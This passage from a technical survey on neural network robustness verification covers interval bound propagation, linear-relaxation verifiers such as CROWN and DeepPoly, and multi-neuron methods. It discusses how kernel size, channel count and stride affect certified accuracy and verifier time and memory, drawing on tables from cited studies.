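| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | ×2 | 55.85 | 56.18 | +0.33 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | ×2 | 60.87 | 62.03 | +1.16 | – |
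| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | ×2 | 62.84 | 63.28 | +0.44 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | ×2 | 34.17 | 33.98 | −0.19 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | ×2 | 34.12 | 34.95 | +0.83 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | ×2 | 19.46 | 19.92 | +0.46 | 0.19 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | ×2 | 21.21 | 21.36 | +0.15 | 0.20 |

Mao and colleagues write that more channels improved certified accuracy in all settings, but it fell from 34.17% to 33.98% with IBP training at ε = 8/255. That fall is within the variation between runs, and so are three of the gains. Counting two further comparisons on MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy rose in ten of eleven cases, which is better evidence than any single comparison. The effect is probably real, but small given that the wider networks had two or four times as many channels.

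The gain was much larger in a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. The network with 100 neurons per layer was probably too small for the task, since it classified only 85.70% of unperturbed digits correctly.

### Why more channels help after training

With random weights, doubling the hidden channels between two convolutions makes IBP's bounds 1.41 times looser. After training, networks with more channels still have looser bounds, but the difference is much smaller. In the fully connected network, quadrupling the neurons lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803, whereas the theoretical upper limit on tightness for a linear network with random weights and the same number of layers would fall by a factor of eight. The larger trained network still had higher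 certified accuracy because its much better fit to the data outweighed the small loss of tightness.

The result on linear bottlenecks suggests why a larger network helps. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so a layer of k neurons can store and reconstruct them even when k is much smaller than the number of pixels d. But an attacker's box extends in all d directions, so k neurons cannot preserve it. With random directions, the radius of the reconstructed box is proportional to k under IBP and to √k in the optimal case, so better bounds would remove only part of the growth.

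With k = d, a linear network can return its input unchanged by copying each value through its own hidden neuron, which avoids the widening. It can also do this by projecting the input onto random perpendicular directions and reversing the projection in the next layer. In the second case, IBP multiplies the radius by about 64 on average for d = 100, according to the exact formula that Mao and colleagues derive. Extra neurons therefore make tight solutions available. Random weights almost never produce one, but training on IBP bounds can move the network towards one.

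This is an argument by analogy, since a classifier doesn't need to reconstruct its input. Inactive neurons may also be part of the explanation. IBP training leaves most neurons permanently off, and a network with more channels has more active neurons left for classification. Adding layers offers neither advantage as directly, because every extra layer creates new paths that can cancel.

The benefit of extra channels may also be specific to training on bounds. Mao and colleagues contrast their result with a 2021 study of adversarial training by Wu, Chen and colleagues, in which larger layers improved ordinary accuracy but made networks less stable under perturbation.

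### Plain, residual and grouped networks

Shi and colleagues compared CNN-7 with two residual networks with more elaborate designs. One was a wide residual network, which has many channels, and the other was ResNeXt, which uses grouped convolutions, here with two groups. All three networks had a hidden fully connected layer of 512 neurons and batch normalisation after every layer. The table converts the paper's error rates to verified accuracy, the share of test images that IBP alone could certify.

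| Data and ε | CNN-7 (%) | Wide residual network (%) | ResNeXt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.97 | 88.24 | 86.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.42 | 34.09 | 33.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.64 | 17.25 | 14.22 |

The plain network did best on all three datasets, although its lead over the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 was about as large as the variation between runs. It was also the fastest to train on CIFAR-10, taking about half as long as either of the others.

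ResNeXt's last place does not show that grouping is harmful, because a fair test would change only the number of groups. Two groups reduce the difference gain by a factor of only 1.41, and the networks also differ in their residual connections, number of layers and channel counts. On TinyImageNet, where ResNeXt was furthest behind, Shi and colleagues had reduced the channel setting for its inner layers from 32 to 8.

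They did make one change to the wide residual network, removing its average pooling layer because it made the results worse with every training method they tried. Average pooling doesn't widen intervals, but it can loosen the bounds if it directly follows a convolution, and it always discards information. The experiment doesn't show whether the looser bounds or the lost information made the results worse.

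### What initialisation and batch normalisation add

Shi and colleagues also tested their IBP initialisation, which keeps the expected interval width constant from layer to layer, and two penalties that apply while ε is increasing during training. One penalises layers whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's, and the other penalises an imbalance between neurons that are always on and those that are always off. The table gives CNN-7's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs.

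| Batch normalisation | IBP initialisation | Both penalties | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 30.57 |
| After convolutions only | No | No | 30.79 |
| After every layer | No | No | 32.99 |
| After every layer | Yes | No | 32.37 |
| After every layer | No | Yes | 33.66 |
| After every layer | Yes | Yes | 34.42 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 30.09 |

Batch normalisation had the largest effect, 2.4 percentage points, and nearly all of it came from the hidden fully connected layer, which has by far the largest difference gain in the network. Without batch normalisation, the initialisation and the penalties together gave no improvement, which is consistent with the earlier point that a network can satisfy a width penalty by shrinking its signals.

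IBP initialisation lowered verified accuracy by 0.6 points on its own but raised it by 0.8 points when combined with the penalties. Both effects are small (the standard deviation between runs is about 0.3) and are consistent with the earlier calculation that rescaling the weights cannot tighten the bounds.

The initial scale of the weights still seems to affect training. When Shi and colleagues replaced the default Xavier weights with the larger Kaiming weights, verified accuracy fell from 32.99% to 31.93%. This may be because an optimiser step of a given size changes small weights by a larger proportion, so training can move away from a poor starting point faster. Shi and colleagues also found IBP initialisation more useful in a deeper network, a ResNeXt on TinyImageNet, mainly in the early epochs.

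### Do later benchmarks confirm the findings?

Two large re-evaluations have appeared since these experiments, but both keep CNN-7 fixed in their main comparisons, so they test the claims about architecture only indirectly. The closest check on network size in CTBENCH uses a smaller five-layer network, CNN-5, on MNIST at ε = 0.3. CNN-5 reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% with IBP, 92.62% with SABR and 92.49% with MTL-IBP, compared with 93.80%, 93.68% and 93.90% for CNN-7. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy rises with depth up to seven layers. But the CTBENCH experiments trained CNN-5 with settings tuned for CNN-7, which may have put the smaller network at a disadvantage.

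Their results also show that tuning can help as much as adding channels. With better settings, the standard CNN-7 reached 63.61% with SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, slightly more than the 63.28% of the earlier network with twice as many channels. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuned IBP training reached 93.80% with the standard network, against 93.35% for the earlier one with four times as many. Comparing a large network from one paper with a small one from another is therefore a poor way to judge the effect of architecture. More channels may still help, since a larger network might gain from tuning too.

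Kaulen and colleagues went further in 2026, running 300 automated trials for each method and benchmark to tune the learning rate, the training schedule and each method's own settings. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this search improved the best earlier SABR results by more than one point in both ordinary and certified accuracy. They also found that every method did worse when tuned on separate images instead of the test images. Tuning on the test images is common in this field, so published figures are somewhat too high. Most of the gains from extra channels are smaller than one point, and these tuning effects could easily obscure them.

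At ε = 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including plain IBP, got broadly similar results and that progress had stalled. Doubling the channel count also had its least consistent effect at this ε, with a small loss for IBP and a gain for SABR.

The evidence on kernel size is much weaker. Morawiecki and colleagues tested their penalty on interval widths in three convolutional networks: a small one with 4×4 kernels, a medium one with both 3×3 and 4×4 kernels, and a large one with 3×3 kernels. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the small network had the highest verified accuracy, at 39.9%, compared with 38.2% for the medium network and 36.1% for the large one. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the large network did best, with 84.4% compared with 78.7% for the small one. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the small network did best with the extra penalty and the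 large one did best without it.

The small network's CIFAR-10 figure needs particular caution because it is more than four points above 35.41%, the best CTBENCH result at the same ε, which came from a larger network, extensive tuning and a complete verifier. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that their large network overfitted because they kept a training schedule designed for plain IBP. Their three networks also differ in channel count, stride and number of layers, so even a consistent ranking could not have isolated the effect of kernel size.

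## Do methods that track relations between neurons remove the loss of precision?

IBP loses precision because it treats hidden values as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. Some verifiers track this dependence and lose no precision between affine layers. However, they introduce an error at every unstable ReLU, and this error also grows with kernel size and channel count.

### Exact bounds through affine layers

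One way to record the dependence is a zonotope, which expresses every value in the network through the same set of independent variables, called noise symbols. Each noise symbol ranges over [−1, 1]. In the running example, pixel j is 0.5 + 0.1e_j, where e_j is its noise symbol. The kernel (1, −2, 1) produces the hidden values

h₁ = 0.1e₁ − 0.2e₂ + 0.1e₃ and h₂ = 0.1e₂ − 0.2e₃ + 0.1e₄,

and the kernel (1, 1) adds them to give 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ − 0.1e₃ + 0.1e₄. The radius is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 0.4, which is exact, whereas IBP gives 0.8. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built the verifier DeepZ on zonotopes in 2018.

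Linear-relaxation methods store two linear bounds for each neuron, one below it and one above it, in terms of earlier neurons. The best-known are CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. To bound a neuron, these methods work backwards from it, a procedure called backsubstitution. In the example, the verifier starts with y = h₁ + h₂ and replaces each hidden value by its formula in the pixels, which gives

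y = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄.

Backsubstitution inserts the pixel ranges only at this point and obtains [−0.4, 0.4]. In effect, it multiplies the two layers' matrices before taking absolute values, so it gives the optimal box for any kernel size and channel count in a network without ReLUs.

Verifiers also apply backsubstitution to the margin, the difference between two output scores. In a small network from the DeepPoly paper, one score lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1 for the margin, so the proof fails. Backsubstituting the margin gives [1, 4], which proves that the first score is always higher.

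### The error at an unstable ReLU

Both kinds of method are exact at every ReLU except the unstable ones. If the input z of an unstable neuron ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, a linear-relaxation method uses the bounds

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error as the area between the upper and lower lines and the ReLU. DeepPoly sets α to minimise the area between the two lines. This area is ½·u·(u − l) for α = 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for α = 1, so DeepPoly uses α = 0 when u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise.

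Keeping both lower lines would give a triangle of area ½·u·(−l), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of combinations of lower lines would double with every unstable neuron connected to a later neuron by a positive weight.

A zonotope has to bound the ReLU between two parallel lines. In DeepZ, both lines have slope u/(u − l), and the area between them is u·(−l), which is never smaller than the area between DeepPoly's lines. CROWN's predecessor Fast-Lin also used parallel lines. CROWN chooses the lower line's slope separately for each neuron, which increased the perturbation it could prove safe by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

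We can see the effect by putting a ReLU after each hidden value in the example. Both ReLU inputs range over [−0.4, 0.4], so each upper line is 0.5h + 0.2.

| Method | Bounds on ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 0.8] | 0.4 |
| DeepZ | [−0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 |
| DeepPoly | [0, 0.6] | 0.3 |
| Optimal box | [0, 0.4] | 0.2 |

DeepPoly removes half of IBP's excess. Its upper bound is 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.4, in which the pixels contribute 0.2 and the constants 0.4. The pixel terms cancel as they did without the ReLUs, but the constants cannot, because each is positive and an upper bound uses the upper line only for neurons with positive weights. DeepZ's interval is as wide as IBP's but lies lower.

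### From fan-in to loose output bounds

The ReLU error depends on the bounds l and u, which depend on the architecture. A larger fan-in widens the input intervals relative to the signals, so more intervals contain zero and each unstable neuron has a larger error.

The table shows this effect for the first layer of an untrained network. We calculated the values rather than taking them from published measurements, assuming colour images with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, Gaussian weights of any scale and no biases. The last column compares the average height of the upper line above the ReLU, measured at the centre of each interval and relative to the signal.

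| Kernel | Fan-in | Unstable at ε = 2/255 | Unstable at ε = 8/255 | Average error at ε = 8/255 (3×3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 27 | 5% | 21% | 1.00 |
| 5×5 | 75 | 9% | 34% | 2.75 |
| 7×7 | 147 | 12% | 46% | 5.31 |

The average error grows almost in proportion to fan-in because it is roughly the product of an interval's radius relative to the signal and the share of unstable neurons. The relative radius grows with the square root of fan-in, and so does the share of unstable neurons while that share is small.

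The errors from linear relaxation add up in the next layer, so the channel count matters there. With 3×3 kernels, Kaiming weights and ε = 8/255, these errors raise the second layer's upper bounds by about 0.18 standard deviations of the signal with 64 input channels, and by 0.36 with 256. The small-ε formula gives an optimal radius of about 0.41 standard deviations in that layer for any large channel count, while IBP's radius is 3.5 with 64 channels and 7.0 with 256. Linear relaxation therefore removes most of IBP's loss at this depth, but its remaining error still doubles when the channel count quadruples. In deeper layers, the looser bounds make more neurons unstable, which adds further error.

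### Where IBP gives better bounds

Tracking relations does not always give a tighter bound than IBP. For example, if the second layer has the kernel (1, −1), the output is ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). Adding a bias of 0.01 to h₂ changes its interval to [−0.39, 0.41], so DeepPoly's area rule sets α = 1. The lower line then allows ReLU(h₂) to be negative, which never happens. Backsubstitution to the pixels gives an upper bound of 0.79 for the output, while IBP gives the exact upper bound, 0.4.

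The same reversal occurs in trained networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and verified them with both IBP and CROWN. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP failed to certify 5.83% of the test images and CROWN failed on 7.05%. At ε = 0.3, IBP failed on 10.68% and CROWN on 65.26%, and at ε = 0.4, IBP failed on 16.76% and CROWN on almost every image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP failed on 73.34% and CROWN on 82.68%.

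This is probably because IBP training had already removed most of the looseness that CROWN could have removed, while CROWN's own error at unstable neurons remained. A verifier can guard against this by computing a candidate bound at every layer during backsubstitution and keeping the tightest one. In the example, that restores the bound of 0.4, provided the verifier lets the interval for each ReLU's output start at zero.

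### CROWN-IBP

Full CROWN and DeepPoly run backsubstitution for hidden neurons as well as the output, because the ReLU bounds require l and u at every layer. Most of the computation goes into these hidden-layer bounds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation because it takes l and u from IBP and runs backsubstitution only from the output.

CROWN-IBP lets path weights cancel in the final pass, but it computes its ReLU bounds from IBP's intervals, so it keeps much of IBP's sensitivity to architecture. The first layer is unaffected because IBP is exact there. In an untrained network with 3×3 kernels and 64 channels, however, IBP's intervals for the second layer are about 8.5 times as wide as the optimal ones at small ε. If a neuron's interval is centred on zero, the upper line of its ReLU bound is then about 8.5 times as high at zero as it needs to be.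 Many stable neurons also appear unstable. Larger kernels and more hidden channels make both problems worse.

CROWN-IBP was designed for training, where it did better than IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training on a weighted mix of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds cut the share of uncertified test images from 55.88% to 46.03%.

The choice of bound also affected the weights. In a small MNIST network trained with an earlier linear-relaxation method, the largest absolute weight sum in the second convolutional layer did not grow during training and began to fall when ε reached about 0.2. With CROWN-IBP, it kept rising. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on linear relaxations alone restricts a network too much at large ε.

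### How much training changes the comparison

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) made an early large comparison of the two approaches in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. Their verifier, GPUPoly, computes DeepPoly's bounds on a graphics processor as precisely as the original. The table gives the results for their convolutional networks on the full test sets of 10,000 images. DiffAI is a training method that minimises a bound from abstract interpretation, as IBP training does.

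| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSuper | Normal | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 |
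| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_2_255 | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_8_255 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

On the normally trained ConvSuper, tracking relations in every layer increased the share of correctly classified images with proofs from zero to 90%. On IBP_large_0.4, which has twice as many neurons and was tested with a much larger ε, it added proofs for six images out of 9,820. Müller and colleagues explain that an inexact verifier loses precision only at unstable neurons, and that networks trained to be provably robust have relatively few of these.

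ConvSuper and IBP_large_0.4 differ in size, training and ε, so this pair alone can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Two other pairs are better evidence. The two MNIST IBP_large networks are listed with the same size, depth and training method, yet GPUPoly's advantage was 3,051 images on the first and 6 on the second. Their names suggest that the first was trained for ε = 0.2 and tested at 0.258, while the second was trained for 0.4 and tested at 0.3.

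The study also tests two versions of ResNet18, a residual network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, CROWN-IBP proved none of the 823 correctly classified images robust at ε = 1/500, and GPUPoly proved 648. After DiffAI training, CROWN-IBP proved 138 of 372 at an ε almost 16 times as large, 8/255, and GPUPoly proved 268. Whether the bounds that take less computation are usable on a given architecture can thus depend on training. The study varies neither kernel size nor channel count on its own, so it doesn't show how much either matters once the training is fixed.

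### Optimised slopes

Later verifiers choose the lower slopes by their effect on the final bound instead of by area. α-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust every α within the range 0 to 1. As Le and colleagues point out, DeepPoly is the special case with no steps, and each step requires another full backward pass. In the example with the bias of 0.01, this optimisation would move α from 1 to 0 and lower the bound from 0.79 to 0.4.

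Changing α cannot improve the bound of 0.6 on ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), because that bound uses only the upper lines, which contain no α. Even a linear program with both lower lines and the upper line for each neuron gives 0.6. This limit on methods that relax each neuron separately is known as the convex relaxation barrier, which Shmuel and Katz (2026) describe in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

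### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation overcomes the barrier by using constraints that link several ReLUs. In the example, h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.4, so if both ReLUs are on, their outputs sum to at most 0.4. If only one is on, its output is at most 0.4. The joint constraint ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ 0.4 therefore holds, and it makes the bound exact.

The hard part is finding useful constraints among thousands of neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) obtains them from a search that splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases. If the verifier has proved the property when neurons 1 and 3 are both off, it can add the constraint z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 for the rest of the search. Here z is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. The method, BICCOS, also tries to drop neurons from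 each constraint, since a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more cases.

The table gives certified accuracy on four convolutional networks. β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with the same kind of search, and GCP-CROWN adds constraints from a general-purpose integer-programming solver. The last column gives an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier could certify.

| Network and ε | β-CROWN (%) | GCP-CROWN (%) | BICCOS (%) | Upper limit (%) |
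|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 2/255 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |

BICCOS comes within one percentage point of the limit on both CNN-A-Adv networks, but remains 10.5 points below it on CNN-B-Adv. Its gains were small on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, where the integer-programming solver was too slow to be useful. On the 2024 competition's TinyImageNet benchmark, it proved 140 properties, compared with 135 for β-CROWN and a limit of 157. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN includes both BICCOS and optimised slopes.

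Shmuel and Katz reduce the computation differently, by using a heuristic to select a few neurons and deriving joint constraints only for those. Adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more problems in 17% less time. They tested it only on fully connected MNIST networks, so its benefit for convolutional networks is unknown.

### Perturbations limited by Euclidean distance

The remaining looseness is much larger when the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance instead of a change per pixel. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace this looseness to the boxes that α-CROWN still uses for the inputs of each ReLU layer. α-CROWN's optimised bound for a layer would be exact if the hidden values could take every combination in the box, but the box includes impossible combinations, such as h₁ = h₂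 = 0.4 in the running example. For a Euclidean ball in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds an ellipsoid to the box and proves that this can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n for a network with one neuron. But its ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, and multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts them. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape, which for a convolution means tracking how pairs of inputs interact. Two inputs interact only if some patch contains both, so for a k×k kernel each input position interacts with at most (2k − 1)² positions, which is 25 for a 3×3 kernel and 81 for a 5×5 kernel.

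On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 32/255, α-CROWN certified 0.5% of the images, SDP-CROWN 9%, and the new method 39.5%, even though it kept the tilted shape only for the first layer. Adding a search over unstable neurons raised this to 49%, compared with 13.5% for BICCOS. An attack left 63.5% of the images correctly classified, so imprecise bounds may still be preventing certification of up to 14.5% of the images.

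## How do these choices set the time and memory a verifier needs?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores two numbers for every neuron. Linear-relaxation methods such as DeepPoly also store a coefficient for each earlier neuron in a bound's formula, which allows path weights to cancel. These coefficients take up most of the memory, and computing them takes most of the time. Kernel size, channel count and stride determine the number of coefficients.

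### The cost of IBP

A convolution with o×o output maps has c_out·o² outputs, each of which takes k²·c_in multiplications. IBP runs two such convolutions per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it needs

2·k²·c_in·c_out·o² multiplications and room for 2·c_out·o² numbers.

Computing interval bounds for a 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 map takes 75.5 million multiplications and stores 131,072 numbers, or about half a megabyte at four bytes each. A 5×5 kernel raises the multiplications to 210 million and leaves the storage unchanged. A stride of 2 divides both the multiplications and the storage by four. Doubling the input and output channels multiplies the multiplications by four and the storage by two. Padding affects them only by changing the output size.

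A graphics processor (GPU) handles these amounts easily. In experiments by Müller and colleagues, even CROWN-IBP, which adds a backward pass from the output scores, took a median of 0.19 to 0.90 milliseconds per image on convolutional networks with up to 230,000 neurons.

### Backsubstitution from every neuron

DeepPoly and full CROWN backsubstitute from every hidden neuron as well as from the output. Müller and colleagues describe each step as a matrix product. The first matrix has a row for each neuron to be bounded and a column for each neuron in the layer the backward pass has reached. Multiplying it by that layer's weight matrix expresses the same bounds in terms of the previous layer.

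If each layer has at most N neurons, each matrix product takes on the order of N³ multiplications. Bounding layer ℓ takes about ℓ products, so a network with L layers needs on the order of L²·N³ multiplications in total.

A fully connected network needs all of this work, but in a convolutional network most of the matrix entries are zero. A 32×32 map with 64 channels has 65,536 neurons, so storing one bound per neuron as a full matrix between two such layers takes 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Müller and colleagues used a GPU with 16 gigabytes and report that standard matrix products ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons in total.

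### Which neurons a bound depends on

Their verifier, GPUPoly, stores coefficients only for a neuron's dependence set, the neurons of an earlier layer that can influence it. In a convolutional network, this set is a square window that extends through all the channels. To find the side W of the window, start with W = 1 for the neuron itself. Going back through a layer with kernel size k and stride s changes W to

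(W − 1)·s + k.

The patches of the first and last neurons in a row of W start (W − 1)·s positions apart, and the last patch is k positions wide, so the row's patches span (W − 1)·s + k positions. In a layer where the dependence set is W positions wide, it contains W² neurons per channel.

In the running example, the output adds two neighbouring hidden values, and each hidden value combines three pixels using the kernel (1, −2, 1). The window is therefore two values wide at the hidden layer and, with stride 1, (2 − 1)·1 + 3 = 4 pixels wide at the input. If the first layer has stride 2, the window covers five pixels, and with stride 3 it covers six.

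The verifier must also compute where the window lies. GPUPoly multiplies the layers' strides together as it moves backward through the network. Without padding, the window for a neuron at position w starts at w times this product.

A neuron's dependence set includes every input channel for an ordinary convolution but only one for a depthwise convolution, because each depthwise filter reads a single channel. With 64 channels, the set contains 25·64 = 1,600 neurons after two ordinary 3×3 layers and 25 after two depthwise 3×3 layers. Placing a 1×1 convolution between the depthwise layers makes the set include all 64 channels again.

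### One transposed convolution per neuron

Backsubstitution through a convolutional layer is a transposed convolution. It multiplies the coefficient of each hidden value by the kernel weights and assigns the products to the patch of inputs used to compute that value. Where patches overlap, it adds the products.

In the running example, the hidden coefficients are (1, 1). The first multiplies a copy of the weights 1, −2 and 1 on pixels 1 to 3, and the second multiplies a copy on pixels 2 to 4. The sum is (1, −1, −1, 1), which gives the earlier formula x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄. With stride 2, the second copy is on pixels 3 to 5 instead, and the sum is (1, −2, 2, −2, 1).

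Between two convolutions, the verifier multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the linear bound on that neuron's ReLU. Because these slopes differ between neurons, two neighbouring outputs end up with different coefficients even though they share a kernel. GPUPoly therefore has to run a separate transposed convolution for every neuron it bounds. Training also works backwards through the network, but it usually starts from a single number, the loss.

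In a residual network, GPUPoly goes back through the two branches of a block separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

### Three designs on a 32×32 image

The table is for an example network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each and a 32×32 input image. It gives the number of coefficients in the bounds on layer 3 in terms of the outputs of layer 1. Computing these bounds takes two backward steps. The last column gives the number of multiplications in the second step only, since the first just copies filter weights and scales them by slopes.

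These figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from published measurements. They cover one bound per neuron, although a verifier needs both an upper and a lower bound. The calculation assumes enough padding that only the stride shrinks the feature maps, and it leaves out the clipping of windows at the border.

| Kernel and stride in all layers | Neurons in layer 3 | Window in layer 1 | Coefficients per neuron | Coefficients in total | Multiplications |
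|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 1 | 65,536 | 5×5 | 1,600 | 105 million | 21.7 billion |
| 5×5, stride 1 | 65,536 | 9×9 | 5,184 | 340 million | 168 billion |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 1,024 | 7×7 | 3,136 | 3.2 million | 0.34 billion |

With 3×3 kernels and stride 1, the coefficients take 0.42 gigabytes per bound, about a fortieth of what the full matrix would take. For both bounds, the second step takes 576 times as many multiplications as IBP needs for the same layer.

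Enlarging the kernel from 3×3 to 5×5 multiplies the storage by 3.2 and the arithmetic by 7.7. The arithmetic grows with the fourth power of the kernel width k because the first window has k² positions and each depends on k² positions in the previous layer.

A stride of 2 in every layer enlarges each neuron's window, but it also leaves layer 3 with 1/64 as many neurons, so the total number of coefficients falls by a factor of 33. The total is 26 million if only layer 1 or only layer 3 has a stride of 2, but 51 million if only layer 2 does, because a stride there also widens the window from 5×5 to 7×7.

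Clipping lowers the three totals by 7%, 13% and 20%, in the order of the table. It has the largest effect in the strided design because its maps are so small.

Doubling all channel counts multiplies the storage by 4, since layer 3 has twice as many neurons and each depends on twice as many neurons in layer 1. It multiplies the arithmetic by 8, because each coefficient is also a sum over twice as many channels in layer 2. Doubling only the channels of layer 2 doubles the arithmetic but doesn't change the number of coefficients relating layer 3 to layer 1.

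Replacing large kernels with stacks of small ones can reduce computation for IBP but increase it for verifiers that use backsubstitution. For example, two 5×5 layers and four 3×3 layers both cover a 9×9 window. With the same channel count throughout, IBP needs 28% fewer multiplications for the four 3×3 layers. Backsubstituting every layer to the input takes about 1.8 times as many multiplications for the 3×3 layers as for the 5×5 layers, because more layers need bounds and each backward pass goes through more layers.

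### Bounds in convolutional form

Early linear-relaxation tools did not exploit the structure of convolutions. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) reports that Fast-Lin and the original CROWN ran on CPUs and accepted only fully connected networks. To verify a convolutional network with them, users first had to write out each convolutional layer as a full matrix.

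*CNN-Cert* avoids this by writing each bound as a convolution. If Φ_r is the output of layer r before its ReLU, the upper bound has the form

Φ_r ≤ A ∗ Φ_{r−1} + B,

where ∗ stands for convolution. To build A, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the slope of the upper line for that ReLU and each negative weight by the slope of the lower line. Replacing Φ_{r−1} by its own formula gives an expression of the same kind, so the verifier can repeat the step until it reaches the image x. If each pixel may change by ε, the final upper bound is

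A ∗ x₀ + B + ε·Σ|A|,

where x₀ is the original image and the sum runs over one output's coefficients. The last term is IBP's absolute-weight-sum rule, applied after the path weights have had a chance to cancel. Since the ReLU slopes differ, A has separate entries for every position, and only its window pattern is that of an ordinary convolution.

For L layers of c filters each on an r×r image with stride 1, *CNN-Cert* gives a verification time proportional to r²·L⁶·k⁴·c³. The equivalent fully connected network would take time proportional to r⁶·L²·c³, which is the L²·N³ from above with N = r²·c. The powers of k and c agree with the three-design calculation. The power of L looks too high, because adding up the multiplications step by step gives only L⁴.

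The measured times grew more slowly than c³. On a four-layer MNIST network with 3×3 kernels, going from 5 to 20 filters would multiply the time by 64 by that formula. *CNN-Cert* took 2.33 seconds per image with 5 filters and 17.27 with 20, which is 7.4 times as long. The 2.33 seconds may include a fixed start-up time, because the 5-filter network took only 0.88 seconds when the attacker's limit was a Euclidean distance, which changes little in the calculation. Using 0.88 seconds for the 5-filter network gives a factor of about 20, still well below 64.

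Fast-Lin took 9.03 and 173.43 seconds on the same two networks, so *CNN-Cert* was 3.9 and 10 times as fast. *CNN-Cert* was only about twice as fast as a version of Fast-Lin that skips the zeros in the matrices, so most of the speedup on the larger network came from not multiplying by zero.

### Patches and full matrices

auto_LiRPA is the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, and it supports IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP on networks written in PyTorch. It stores the coefficients of convolutional layers as patches, which contain only the values inside each neuron's window. To place a patch that spans several layers, a verifier needs their combined kernel size, stride and padding. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the general rule. If a layer with kernel size k₁, stride s₁ and padding p₁ feeds one with k₂,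 s₂ and p₂, the pair has

kernel size (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + k₁, stride s₂·s₁ and padding p₂·s₁ + p₁.

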